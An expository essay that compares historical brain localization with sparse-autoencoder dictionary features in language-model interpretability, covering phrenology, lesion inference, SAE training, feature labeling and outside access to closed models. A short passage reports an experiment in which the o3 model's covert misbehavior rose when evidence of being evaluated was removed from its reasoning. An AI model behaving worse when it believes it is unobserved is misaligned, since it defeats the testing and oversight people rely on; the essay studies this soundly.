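# Where the analogy between brain localization and dictionary features in neural networks fails

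## Brain localization, dictionary features and the analogy between them

Localization is the claim that a function belongs to a particular part of a system. For about two hundred years, physicians, anatomists and psychologists have assigned speech, memory, fear and many other functions to places in the brain. Since 2023, researchers have been doing something that looks similar with artificial neural networks. They split the numbers inside a language model into thousands or millions of components, called dictionary features, and give each one a short name, such as "French text" or "the Golden Gate Bridge".

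This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network does from its internal computations. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) notes that leaders of the field have described it as the neuroscience of artificial neural networks. Critics use the same comparison as a complaint. Researchers labeled many brain regions before they had good evidence for the labels, and a fair number of those labels were later dropped. Perhaps the same will happen to the labels given to features.

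### From Gall's organs to brain scanners

Franz Joseph Gall, a physician in Vienna around 1800, thought that the cortex (the folded outer layer of the brain) was a set of separate organs, one for each of 27 mental faculties. *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping* lists love of offspring, wit and memory for locations among them. Gall believed that a well-developed organ pushed out the skull above it, so a practiced examiner could read character by feeling the bumps. His theory became famous as phrenology. His pupil Johann Spurzheim later raised the number of organs to 37, according to *From the Idea to Its Realization*, a history of neurosurgical technique.

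Gall's reasoning had some basis in observation. *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* reports that he noticed that people with a good memory for words had bulging eyes, and that he knew of several patients who had lost their speech after damage to the frontal lobes. He therefore put verbal memory in the frontal lobes and supposed that large ones pushed the eyes out from behind. The paper also reports that he put the sexual instinct in the cerebellum, at the back of the head, after feeling the burning nape of a widow whom he took for a nymphomaniac. His method did not require him to count people with bulging eyes and poor memories.

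The French physician Pierre Flourens instead experimented on living animals, removing parts of their brains and observing what they could no longer do. Small cuts produced no specific mental deficit, and larger ones produced a general loss of movement and judgment, so he concluded that mental functions were spread over the whole cerebrum. But his instruments were too coarse for precise cuts, as *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?* points out, so the uniformity he reported was partly a result of his tools.

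Opinion swung back in 1861, when the surgeon Paul Broca examined the brain of a dead patient known at the hospital as Tan, after almost the only syllable he could say. Broca found damage in the left frontal lobe and placed articulate speech there. *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience* gives a less flattering account of this than the usual one. Jean-Baptiste Bouillaud had already placed speech in the same area based on hundreds of cases, but few people listened, possibly because he admired Gall. At the start of the 20th century, Pierre Marie objected that the damage to Tan's left hemisphere was extensive, that Broca had studied the brain poorly, and that Tan had had epilepsy since youth and a progressive illness for the eleven years before his death. These objections were fair, but the label Broca gave the area was roughly right despite the weak evidence, since damage to the left frontal lobe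 often disturbs speech production.

Patients with damage further back, in the left temporal lobe, spoke fluently but made no sense and understood little. Carl Wernicke, a German physician of the next generation, explained both kinds of patient with a model in which several simpler sensory, motor and associative processes produce language, and nerve fibers connect the regions that carry them out. According to *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience*, this effectively ended the search for regions that house whole faculties such as language.

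The American psychologist Karl Lashley spent some thirty years looking for the engram, the physical trace that a memory leaves in the brain. He trained rats to run mazes, cut out pieces of their cortex, and tested them again. The rats did worse the more cortex he removed, and it hardly mattered which part. By 1950 he had ruled out many places but had not found the trace. His result reflected the task as much as memory, because a rat can find its way through a maze by sight, smell, touch or the feel of its own movements, and can still use any of these that a cut spares. The result therefore does not establish that memory has no location, though that is the natural reading.

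Neuropsychologists of the 20th century made reasoning from damage much stricter, above all by asking for double dissociations, in which damage to region A impairs task 1 but not task 2, while damage to region B does the reverse. From the 1990s, functional brain imaging let researchers study healthy people too, by measuring changes in blood oxygen in tens of thousands of small volumes of brain while the person did a task. Imaging also introduced new mistakes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) retells the best-known example, a deliberately absurd 2009 study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found regions in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional content, because with so many volumes and no correction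 for the number of tests, some were bound to appear predictive by chance. In a later study, many research groups analyzed the same scans to answer the same question and got different results. Critics also attacked reverse inference, in which a researcher sees activity in a region and concludes that the function the region is named for must be at work.

Recordings from single nerve cells have a parallel history. Physiologists found cells that were active when an animal saw a face, and for a while these cells seemed to explain how brains recognize objects. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe how this explanation gave way to smaller questions. Researchers turned from single cells to the information that many cells carry jointly, and then to how this joint activity unfolds over time. Damaging or electrically stimulating face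 cells did change what animals and people saw, so the cells took part in face perception, but what they computed remained an open question.

### How researchers build a dictionary of features

A language model processes text as a sequence of words or parts of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called the activation, for each position in the text. In the layers most relevant here, each number is the output of one artificial neuron.

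Some neurons are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so no short name fits them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), the paper in which the present method took shape, gives this as the reason for not naming neurons. In the paper's small language model, one neuron was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An older image model had a neuron that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

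Bricken and colleagues favored superposition as the explanation, meaning that the network stores more concepts than the layer has neurons. The network represents each concept as a direction in the space of possible activations instead of as a neuron, and these directions overlap. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles to each other, but a space of several hundred dimensions has room for a vast number that are *nearly* at right angles. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few concepts are present at once, which is usually true of text. A sentence about Korean grammar, for example, is seldom also about web servers.

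If this is right, the job is to recover the directions. For this purpose researchers train a second, much smaller network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on activations that they have collected from the finished model. The SAE turns an activation $x$ into a longer list $z$, the code, and then rebuilds $x$ from the code as well as it can:

$$z = f(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

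The $W$s are tables of learned weights and the $b$s are learned offsets. The function $f$ is usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts all the weights and offsets so as to lower the loss

$$L = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

whose first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second term is the sparsity penalty. Every nonzero entry of the code adds to it, so training arrives at codes in which almost all entries are zero, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly this counts against accuracy. Researchers also hold the columns of $W_{dec}$ at length one. Otherwise, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain, training could shrink the numbers in the code and lengthen the columns to compensate, and the penalty would drop without the code getting any sparser. Newer variants change $f$ or the penalty. A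 "Top-k" SAE, for example, simply keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero.

A dictionary feature is one slot of the code together with its weights. Its column of $W_{dec}$ is a direction in activation space, and its row of $W_{enc}$ and the offset determine when the feature is active.

Here is the whole thing in miniature. Take a layer with two neurons and a dictionary of three features, with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$. Suppose that their labels are "legal text", "French" and "recipes", that all offsets are zero, and that the rows of $W_{enc}$ are $(1, -0.75)$, $(0, 1.25)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$. A French contract produces the activation $x = (2.6, 0.8)$. The three rows give 2, 1 and −0.92. The function $f$ turns the negative number into zero, so the code is $z = (2, 1, 0)$, and the reconstruction is

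$$2\cdot(1,\,0) + 1\cdot(0.6,\,0.8) = (2.6,\,0.8)$$

which is exact. The SAE has rebuilt the activation from "legal text" at strength 2 and "French" at strength 1. The first neuron's 2.6 mixes the two, which is why nobody could have named that neuron. But $3.2\cdot(1, 0) + 1\cdot(-0.6, 0.8)$ is also $(2.6, 0.8)$, and that would be a legal text with recipes in it. The numbers in the activation cannot decide between the two readings. The penalty can, because it comes to $3\lambda$ for the first and $4.2\lambda$ for the second.

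Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries on the activations of the 512 neurons in a one-layer model, using 8 billion data points. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they studied one with 4,096 most closely. They said they were agnostic about whether the model is in some deep sense composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact.

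### Where the labels come from

Nothing in the loss refers to French. Training produces numbered directions, which are named afterwards in a separate process. A program collects the passages on which a feature is most strongly active and gives them to a language model, which proposes what they have in common. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) describes a variant in which the labeling model also looks at the text that follows the point where the feature was active. The resulting labels vary in how specific they are. One feature in layer 25 of Google's small open model Gemma 2 has the label "references to specific tech products and their features". In Bricken's one-layer model, four features were active on the word "growing" in one passage, and the top two pick out the "-ing" form of the verb "grow". Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models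 Through Concept Descriptions*, survey the rapidly growing literature on generating such descriptions for neurons, attention heads and SAE features.

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the part of the system that does the representing, from its content, the thing it represents. Interpretability researchers use "feature" for both, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. Sometimes the word means a direction in activation space, and sometimes it means what that direction represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. It is safer to use "feature" only for the direction and "concept" for what it represents, because separate words make it clear that the link between the two has to be shown.

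### Where the method stands in late 2026

Superposition is still a hypothesis. It predicts polysemantic neurons, but they can also arise without it, as Bricken and colleagues themselves showed with an example. Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common concepts, A to D, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron is on for A alone, the model gets A right and has to guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, even though nothing is in superposition.

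Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who helped make the original case for superposition, made a sharper attack in 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he says he now thinks that he and his colleagues misread it. He retrained the old image model with ordinary improvements to its architecture, and 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, where he had once found almost none. For the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job. The median neuron of 2023 scored zero on Bricken's scale from 0 to 14. The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also finds that neurons are sparse, predictable and open to concise description. If this holds up, much of the reason for training dictionaries goes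 away, but the naming problem remains, because a person or a model still has to look at examples and write down what a unit is for.

Interest in SAEs has meanwhile surged and then receded. Christopher Potts dates the surge from May 2024 to March 2025 in *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), his annotations to a rap lyric he wrote about the field's quarrels. He recalls junior researchers telling him in those months that SAEs were the only conceivable approach to interpretability. The symbol of the period was a version of Anthropic's model Claude that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer, because researchers had amplified the features with that label. Potts has a stake in the dispute, since he helped build a benchmark on which SAEs lost to simple baselines, but the laboratories have also documented the retreat. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's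 team announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems directly relevant to safety. Anthropic's team, whose long-term program had been to decompose models completely into interpretable components, followed in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that its priorities have shifted substantially towards work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

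Dictionaries are still in use despite these problems. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still call SAEs a standard tool for extracting features, though they list many failure modes, and anyone can download trained dictionaries for several open models. Peng, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, report that many features of small dictionaries also appear in all the larger ones, and take this as a reason to scale up. Enthusiasm for SAEs has faded, but the question of what a name for something inside a network is worth remains, because the successors to SAEs keep the naming step or even expand it. Transcoders, a close relative, learn a sparse map from a component's input to its output, and their features need labels just as much. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations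 of LLM Activations*, drop the dictionary. One copy of the model turns an activation into a paragraph of English, and another copy rebuilds the activation from that paragraph.

### The analogy as an argument

People who mention phrenology in this connection often mean it as an insult, and an insult is hard to evaluate. Written out as an argument, the comparison looks like this:

1. Localizers named places in the brain after mental functions.
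2. The names outran the evidence, for reasons that historians and neuroscientists can identify.
3. The labeling of dictionary features shares those reasons.
4. So the names of features deserve the same doubt.

The argument depends only on a similarity in how people study brains and networks, so it would hold even if the two had nothing else in common. It would show that a label's plausibility is no evidence for it, because the labels that failed were plausible too. It would not show that any particular label is wrong, and Broca's was right, or mostly right.

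Premise 1 is plain history. Someone could resist premise 2 by pointing out that localization has been a success: neurosurgeons rely on maps of movement, vision and speech every day. That is true, and it is why the premise concerns the names and their timing. Good names and bad ones went up together, and it took decades of better experiments to sort them. The reasons for the bad ones can be put as six lessons:

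- Recordings are a small, noisy and chosen sample.
- Damage shows need, not role.
- Changing behavior at a site does not show that the function sits there.
- The borders of units partly reflect the method.
- Activity in a unit is weak evidence for the function in the unit's name.
- The list of functions may itself be wrong.

Gall's observations of people with bulging eyes and Broca's study of a single brain illustrate the lesson about samples. Flourens's experiments, in which he cut away parts of animals' brains, illustrate the lesson about method. Wernicke's correction is the standard example of a wrong list of mental functions.

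The argument then depends on premise 3, which at first sight seems well supported. A labeling model that sees only the passages on which a feature is most active works from a chosen sample, as Gall did. The same 512 neurons can yield 512 features or 131,072, depending on the dictionary size the researcher chooses, a much larger difference than that between Gall's 27 organs and Spurzheim's 37. Anyone who raises an alarm when a feature labeled "deception" is active is making a reverse inference. Two groups have independently arrived at versions of the premise. Méloux and colleagues collect cases in which interpretability methods, including SAEs, produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and call these the field's own dead salmon. Hu and colleagues describe a "remarkably similar historical path" in the study of image networks, where researchers first found units with clear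 interpretations and later discovered that a clear interpretation was a poor guide to a unit's importance for the task.

Still, defenders of feature labeling have the most to say about premise 3, and they offer three replies. First, anyone with a network's files can read every weight and every activation. *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) calls this a wealth of data that "any neuroscientist would envy", but adds that all these numbers do not amount to an explanation. Second, a researcher can delete or amplify a single feature exactly, restore it, and run the same input again with almost no effort, which no surgeon could do with a brain. Third, an SAE arrives at its features by minimizing a stated loss, before anyone has named them, whereas Gall started with a list of faculties and looked for their locations in the brain.

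The replies address different lessons: complete access addresses the one about samples, exact intervention the two about damage and changed behavior, and the training objective the one about borders. Premise 3 can therefore fail for one lesson and hold for another, which a general verdict on whether labeling is "like phrenology" would hide. None of the replies directly addresses reverse inference or the list of functions. Complete access helps a little with reverse inference, because a researcher who has all the activations can count how often a feature is active when its concept is absent. But the list of functions comes from the people and language models that write the labels, and no amount of data about the network will correct it by itself.

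## What complete access to weights and activations changes

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher who later worked on *Towards Monosemanticity*, made the fullest case for the advantages of access in his essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). He admits that he knows little about neuroscience, then lists reasons his own job is much easier than a neuroscientist's. Most of them relate to the point that brain recordings are few, noisy and selectively sampled.

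### Olah's list

A neuroscientist can record from only some of the cells in a brain, has limited control over which ones, and can present only a limited number of stimuli. The cells also fatigue, and the signal contains noise. In an artificial neural network, researchers routinely record how every neuron responds to millions of images. These recordings contain no noise, and researchers who forgot a test can run it later on the same, unchanged neurons.

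Neuroscientists have put enormous effort into mapping the connectome, which shows which cells connect to which. But even a complete connectome would not show how strong each connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. In an artificial neural network, these strengths are the weights, and the model file contains all of them. Olah thinks a patient reader can "literally read algorithms directly off the weights".

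An image network also has fewer distinct neurons to study than the brain, because it reuses the same neuron at every place in the picture. Olah puts the first visual area of the human brain at about 150 million neurons, and early vision in the image model InceptionV1 at about 1,000, so a small group can look at every neuron in that part of the model.

Olah next points out that a neuron active on pictures of dog heads might be detecting the whole head, an ear, fur that parts in a certain way, or something unrelated that tends to appear alongside dogs. His remedy is to start from random noise and adjust the picture step by step to make the neuron more active. Whatever appears in the final picture is there because it raised the neuron's activity. Neuroscientists have tried this using an artificial network as a stand-in for the brain, but the resulting picture may contain things that excite only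 the stand-in.

Finally, every brain is different, and researchers soon lose the one they have. Probes have to come out, animals die, and neurons change over time. InceptionV1 is the same file everywhere. Olah and his collaborators all knew neuron 447 of layer 4c as a car detector, and he could recognize by eye which neurons a colleague at another institution had used in something he posted on Twitter. (The list also includes the ease of ablating and editing neurons, and, as a bonus, not having to harm animals.)

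This list is very strong compared with what Gall or Broca had. But Olah was writing about neurons in an image model, and some of the list is weaker when the units are dictionary features in a language model. A language model also reuses its weights, at every position in the text, yet a set of dictionaries for one family of small models can contain 30 million features. At a minute each, one person would need about 250 working years to look at them all, so language models do the labeling. Optimizing the input is also harder with text, because nobody can change a word by a small amount as they can a pixel. Most labels rest instead on collected passages, the kind of correlational evidence Olah was trying to get away from.

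### Two teams with one network and two dictionaries

Everyone who downloads InceptionV1 gets the same neurons, including neuron 447, a car detector, but dictionary features have to be learned by training an SAE. The features it learns depend on the layer, the dictionary size, the sparsity setting, the training text and, to some extent, the random starting point. Two teams that train their own dictionaries on the same model can therefore agree on every activation and still have no feature in common to compare. This partly puts them in the position of two neuroscientists studying different animals.

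The remedy is to publish the dictionary. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) did this in *Gemma Scope* for Google's small open models, Gemma 2. They noted that earlier large dictionaries described proprietary models, which made it hard for others to build on the work. Their main release has more than 400 SAEs with more than 30 million features in total, though many probably overlap. Each SAE was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The project took over a fifth of the computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 and required storing about 20 pebibytes of activations. Few university groups could do that, so most outsiders use dictionaries released by a company.

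The second edition of Gemma Scope is even larger. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes dictionaries for every layer of all ten Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. The project took roughly 110 petabytes of storage and over a trillion trained parameters, according to Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*. Other companies have followed, including Alibaba, whose *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven Qwen models.

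These releases restore much of Olah's last advantage. A researcher can write "layer 53, feature 50705", and anyone can look up that feature on a public website and dispute its label. But a feature number identifies a feature only if the dictionary is also specified. For layer 12 of the smallest Gemma 2 model, Lieberum and colleagues released dictionaries of seven sizes, from about 16,000 features to a million, each at several levels of sparsity. Researchers who refer to the same dictionary share a convention for dividing up the activations, which can be useful even if it isn't correct.

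The shared dictionaries also don't cover everything in the network. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the makers of both Gemma Scopes and of Llama Scope, a similar set for Meta's Llama, left out the markers for the start and end of a text. The makers of Qwen-Scope filtered out unusually large activations without giving the exact threshold. The same paper measured how much of the variation in the activations some of these dictionaries fail to reconstruct, where 0 percent is a perfect reconstruction and 100 percent is no better than always guessing the average activation. On layer 6 of Llama-3.1-8B, a dictionary with 32,000 features misses 40 percent, and one four times as large still misses 33 percent. The missed variation may not matter much to what the model does, and Lieberum and colleagues warn that this measure ignores downstream effects. Still, a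 researcher who has every activation but reads them through such a dictionary has an incomplete record.

Outsiders often cannot repeat the training of a released dictionary. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the popular releases and lists the training text of both Gemma Scopes and of Qwen-Scope as proprietary. Although anyone can use these dictionaries, only the company that made each one can train another on the same text and check whether the same features appear.

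### Who has the weights

All of this applies to models whose weights are public. The strongest models of 2026 are closed, and most people who work with them see only their text output. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) describes a resulting split in which laboratories study their own models in private, while academics study small open ones and hope the findings carry over.

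They also tested a version of that hope. They gave eleven models, eight open and three closed, 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. Then they deleted the sentences of each prompt one at a time and measured how far the model's answer moved. For a typical pair of one open and one closed model, the open model's answers accounted for 67 percent of the variation in the closed model's answers. For the effects of deleting sentences, the figure was 40 percent. So models that gave the same answer often relied on different sentences. Part of this gap comes from both models answering correctly, and across the whole set of models the gap reverses on questions that both get right. The test also doesn't measure features directly, because it compares models only by how they respond to changed inputs. But it gives little support for assuming that a "deception" feature found in an open model also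 exists in a closed one.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), from a safety lab that tests models for deception, describes outside evaluators' access to closed models as voluntary for the companies and argues that it should include activations. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models already counts activations, where appropriate, as part of adequate access for a company's in-house evaluators.

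Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reports that in the autumn Anthropic let researchers from METR, an outside evaluator, into its internal systems for safety reviews. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire's assignment is closest to this subject. Its interpretability researchers will analyze model internals, mainly for OpenAI's staff, and publish findings as the work goes on, according to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He thinks it looks a lot like contract work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its part involves a team of six for four months under "scoped rules of access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry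 it won't be enough* (2026) describes the program as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

So only employees of a few companies and a small number of guests can record everything in the strongest models. This makes it especially hard for outsiders to check feature labels. Pierre Marie could dispute Broca's reading of Tan's brain using the brain itself and the medical history, but a reader who doubts a company's label for a feature of its closed model can examine only the examples the company chose to publish.

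### A chip with nothing hidden

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) examines a case of complete access. It applies the standard methods of neuroscience to a machine that engineers understand completely, so that the answers can be checked. The machine is the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I, variants of which ran the Commodore 64 and the Atari game console.

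Another group had already removed the chip's casing with hot sulfuric acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how the transistors connect. The reconstruction has 3,510 transistors. A simulator built from this wiring gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes per second of simulation. By the paper's estimate, most brain recordings cover hundreds of cells over tens of minutes.

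Jonas and Kording used three games as behaviors (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) and simulated ten seconds of each. Nobody played, because the simulation was too slow and had no working joystick, so they observed only the games starting up.

They also knew what a good answer would look like, because computer science students learn it. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. The decoded instruction switches on the right parts, such as an adder that sums the contents of two registers (small stores of one byte each), and the processor puts the result back in a register or in memory. Then it fetches the next instruction. The adder is made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

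The first experiment on the running chip was the equivalent of damaging a brain one cell at a time. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether the game still drew its first frame. In 1,565 cases nothing happened, and in 1,560 cases all three games failed. Another 200 transistors stopped two of the games, and 186 stopped only one. (These numbers add up to one more than the chip has, which makes no difference here.)

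The chip has no transistors dedicated to Donkey Kong, although the usual logic of lesion studies would label some of the 186 that way. Its transistors make up simple parts such as adders, which any program may use. Suppose that the start-up code of Donkey Kong includes an instruction that the other two games lack. Every transistor needed only for that instruction will then look specific to Donkey Kong until somebody tests a fourth game that uses it too. Jonas and Kording recorded everything the chip did, but only on the inputs they had picked, and they doubted that their result would generalize to other games.

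The other methods produced results that look familiar from brain research:

- A few transistors were strongly "tuned" to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. None of the five that the paper displays has a direct role in setting brightness.
- The averaged activity of whole regions showed rhythms much like those of brains, which were by-products of the computation.
- A statistical test of which regions influence which got some connections right. It also missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in Pitfall, which certainly exists.

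Jonas and Kording also used non-negative matrix factorization, which rebuilds the activity of all the transistors as a sum of a few patterns, each at a strength of zero or more. An SAE does much the same with far more patterns, most of them inactive at any moment. Jonas and Kording chose the number of patterns, six, by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. They compared these patterns with 25 signals whose purpose in the chip they knew, and found good matches. Two of the patterns followed the clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

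"Clock" and "read/write" would be fair labels for these patterns, and more accurate than most of what Gall wrote. But they explain very little, because someone who had only the labels would not know that the chip fetches instructions or adds numbers.

Chlenski and colleagues found something similar in language models. Attention patterns record how much a model draws on each earlier part of a text, and anyone with the weights can compute them exactly. In the open models, these patterns agreed closely with one another but predicted almost nothing about which sentences would change the answer when deleted. An outsider can measure the effect of deleting a sentence without seeing inside the model.

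### Better methods and the circuit diagram

Jonas and Kording largely accept the objection that these were poor methods. They describe their work as a check on the naïve use of standard tools, and say that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with their current approaches. They would have liked to run custom code that repeated a single arithmetic operation, so that they could clearly interpret the effects of damaging the chip. They also warn against generalizing too quickly from processors to brains. They did not try an SAE, so their study cannot show that one would have failed.

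Interpretability researchers can follow this advice more easily than neuroscientists because they can give a model any input they like. But while a 6502 programmer can consult a list of the processor's instructions and write code that uses only one, nobody has such a list for a language model, so researchers can't be sure that a given prompt calls on a single operation. A model may also behave differently when it is tested. In an experiment that Apollo Research ran with OpenAI, the o3 model's rate of covert misbehavior rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent when researchers removed passages about possibly being evaluated from its written reasoning. Even a complete recording of a model's activations may therefore underrepresent misbehavior if it is made only on prompts that look like tests.

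A second objection is that Jonas and Kording barely used the wiring. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, retells an old joke about an engineer and a biologist trying to understand a radio. The engineer traces the parts and draws a circuit diagram, while the biologist gets a hundred radios, removes one transistor from each and listens for odd noises. Jonas and Kording had the full diagram but mostly worked like the biologist. They analyzed the wiring directly only once, using a program to sort the transistors around three registers into types by their connections. The program found some real groups, such as the transistors that hold stored values, but it did not follow signals from gate to gate, which is how an engineer would have found an adder.

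This objection supports Olah's claim about reading algorithms off the weights, and so does a real success he mentions in his essay. In 2021, Cammarata and colleagues rewrote a large part of a network from scratch and spliced their version into the model. Jonas and Kording mention almost the same test for understanding a brain region, which is whether someone can replace it with a synthetic part. So complete access can lead to an explanation, at least in a kind of network where researchers already understood many neurons fairly well.

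For language models, the difficulty is knowing what to trace. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, a reply to the microprocessor study, suggests working out what each module does and then using the wiring to put the modules together. But nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether it has a hierarchy of them at all. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a network's weights to a compiled computer program, which a reverse engineer can make readable only by finding the variables. Dictionary features are a proposal about what the network's variables are, so any errors in the dictionary carry over into an account of the weights in terms of features.

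### What remains of the lesson about samples

Anyone who has a network's weights can avoid two problems with brain recordings, which are often noisy and small. A researcher can record every neuron without noise, on as much text as the budget allows. Unlike a brain, the network also does not die, so other researchers can use a published dictionary to examine the same feature years later. For closed models, only the companies and the people they give access to have these advantages.

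Even with complete access, someone still chooses the sample of text on which the SAE trains. That access makes counterexamples to a label easy to find, but a labeling program that uses only the examples with the strongest activations is no more likely to find them than Gall was.

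## What exact ablation shows about a feature's role

A researcher who can read a network's activations can also delete part of them and see what the model then gets wrong. Neurologists use this approach, called lesion inference, when they conclude that a part of the brain produced an ability because damage to that part removed it. Broca reasoned this way about his patient Tan. Defenders of feature labels point out that their deletions are exact, unlike strokes. This exactness removes several of the old problems with lesion inference, but not those that arise because the parts of a system depend on one another.

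### Where lesion inference goes wrong in brains

Most human lesions come from strokes or accidents, and a stroke kills whatever tissue the blocked artery supplied. *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) describes the consequences. Some arteries block more often than others, so strokes seldom damage the back of the cortex, and the damage almost never follows the borders between functional areas. Stroke patients tend to be old and have other illnesses, and their brains already differed from one another before the stroke. Researchers usually see them days, weeks or years after the injury, when the brain may already have reorganized.

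Lesion studies can assign a function to the wrong part of the brain because of how the arteries are laid out. In *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014) took scans of 581 stroke patients and simulated the deficits, so they knew which areas were responsible. In one simulation, damage to at least a fifth of either of two areas, one in the parietal lobe and one in the frontal lobe, caused a deficit 90 percent of the time. The standard analysis, which tests each small volume of brain separately, placed the function mostly outside both areas, with its center in the temporal lobe. Strokes that damage a critical area tend to damage the same nearby uninvolved areas, and the analysis cannot tell them apart. Adding patients or repeating the study does not correct the error, because it is consistent.

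Damage to one brain region can also make a distant, healthy region less active by cutting off its input. Neurologists call this diaschisis, from the Greek for "shocked throughout", as *Characterization of structural and functional network organization after focal prefrontal lesions* explains.

Double dissociation was meant to make it safer to infer a region's function from the effects of damage. If damage to region A impairs only task 1, task 1 may just be harder and suffer from any damage. Finding that damage to region B impairs only task 2 rules out that explanation. But suppose A only keeps a third region active, which does the computation for task 1, and B only keeps a fourth region active, which does the computation for task 2. Researchers would then see a perfect double dissociation and assign both functions to the wrong regions.

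Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000), in *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, tested this worry by simulation. They damaged parts of a model of the connections between the thalamus and the cortex, tracked how the loss of activity spread, and then drew the inferences that neuropsychologists would draw. Every conventional type of inference, including double dissociation, readily assigned functions to the wrong structures. In a simple network that reproduced how an animal turns toward things, however, a formal analysis that used the connections did recover which structures contributed to which functions. They thought that knowing the connections was necessary for such inferences but not sufficient.

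Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, describe cases in which a second lesion undoes the harm of the first. For example, after damage to the visual cortex on one side of the brain, damage to the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, can partly restore vision. The effects of single lesions would not predict this. Strictly speaking, they write, researchers can infer what a region contributes only from every combination of intact and damaged regions. Eight regions in one hemisphere have 256 combinations, far more than their 148 patients supplied, so they trained a statistical model to estimate the results for the rest.

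### Birds that lost their song for a day

A precise intervention can also mislead. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this most clearly, in zebra finches. An adult male sings one learned song. A brain area called HVC is thought to generate the song's timing, and a smaller area, Nif, sends excitatory signals to HVC.

Otchy and colleagues first destroyed Nif permanently in five birds. When these birds started singing again two days later, their songs were much the same as before. The researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into Nif in five birds. These birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs had degraded into something like the babble of young birds. By the usual logic, the two experiments lead to opposite conclusions about whether song needs Nif.

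In recordings from freely moving birds, a permanent lesion of Nif on one side immediately reduced activity in HVC, and some of the first songs were badly degraded. By the second day, both the song and the pattern of activity in HVC had recovered, apparently because HVC's neurons had adjusted to the loss of input from Nif. So HVC had been able to produce the song all along, and the sudden loss of input had only disrupted it temporarily.

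They found the same mismatch in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. In one rat, silencing the motor cortex with a low dose of the drug ruined the skill, but when they later destroyed the area and tested the rat ten days afterwards, they saw no effect.

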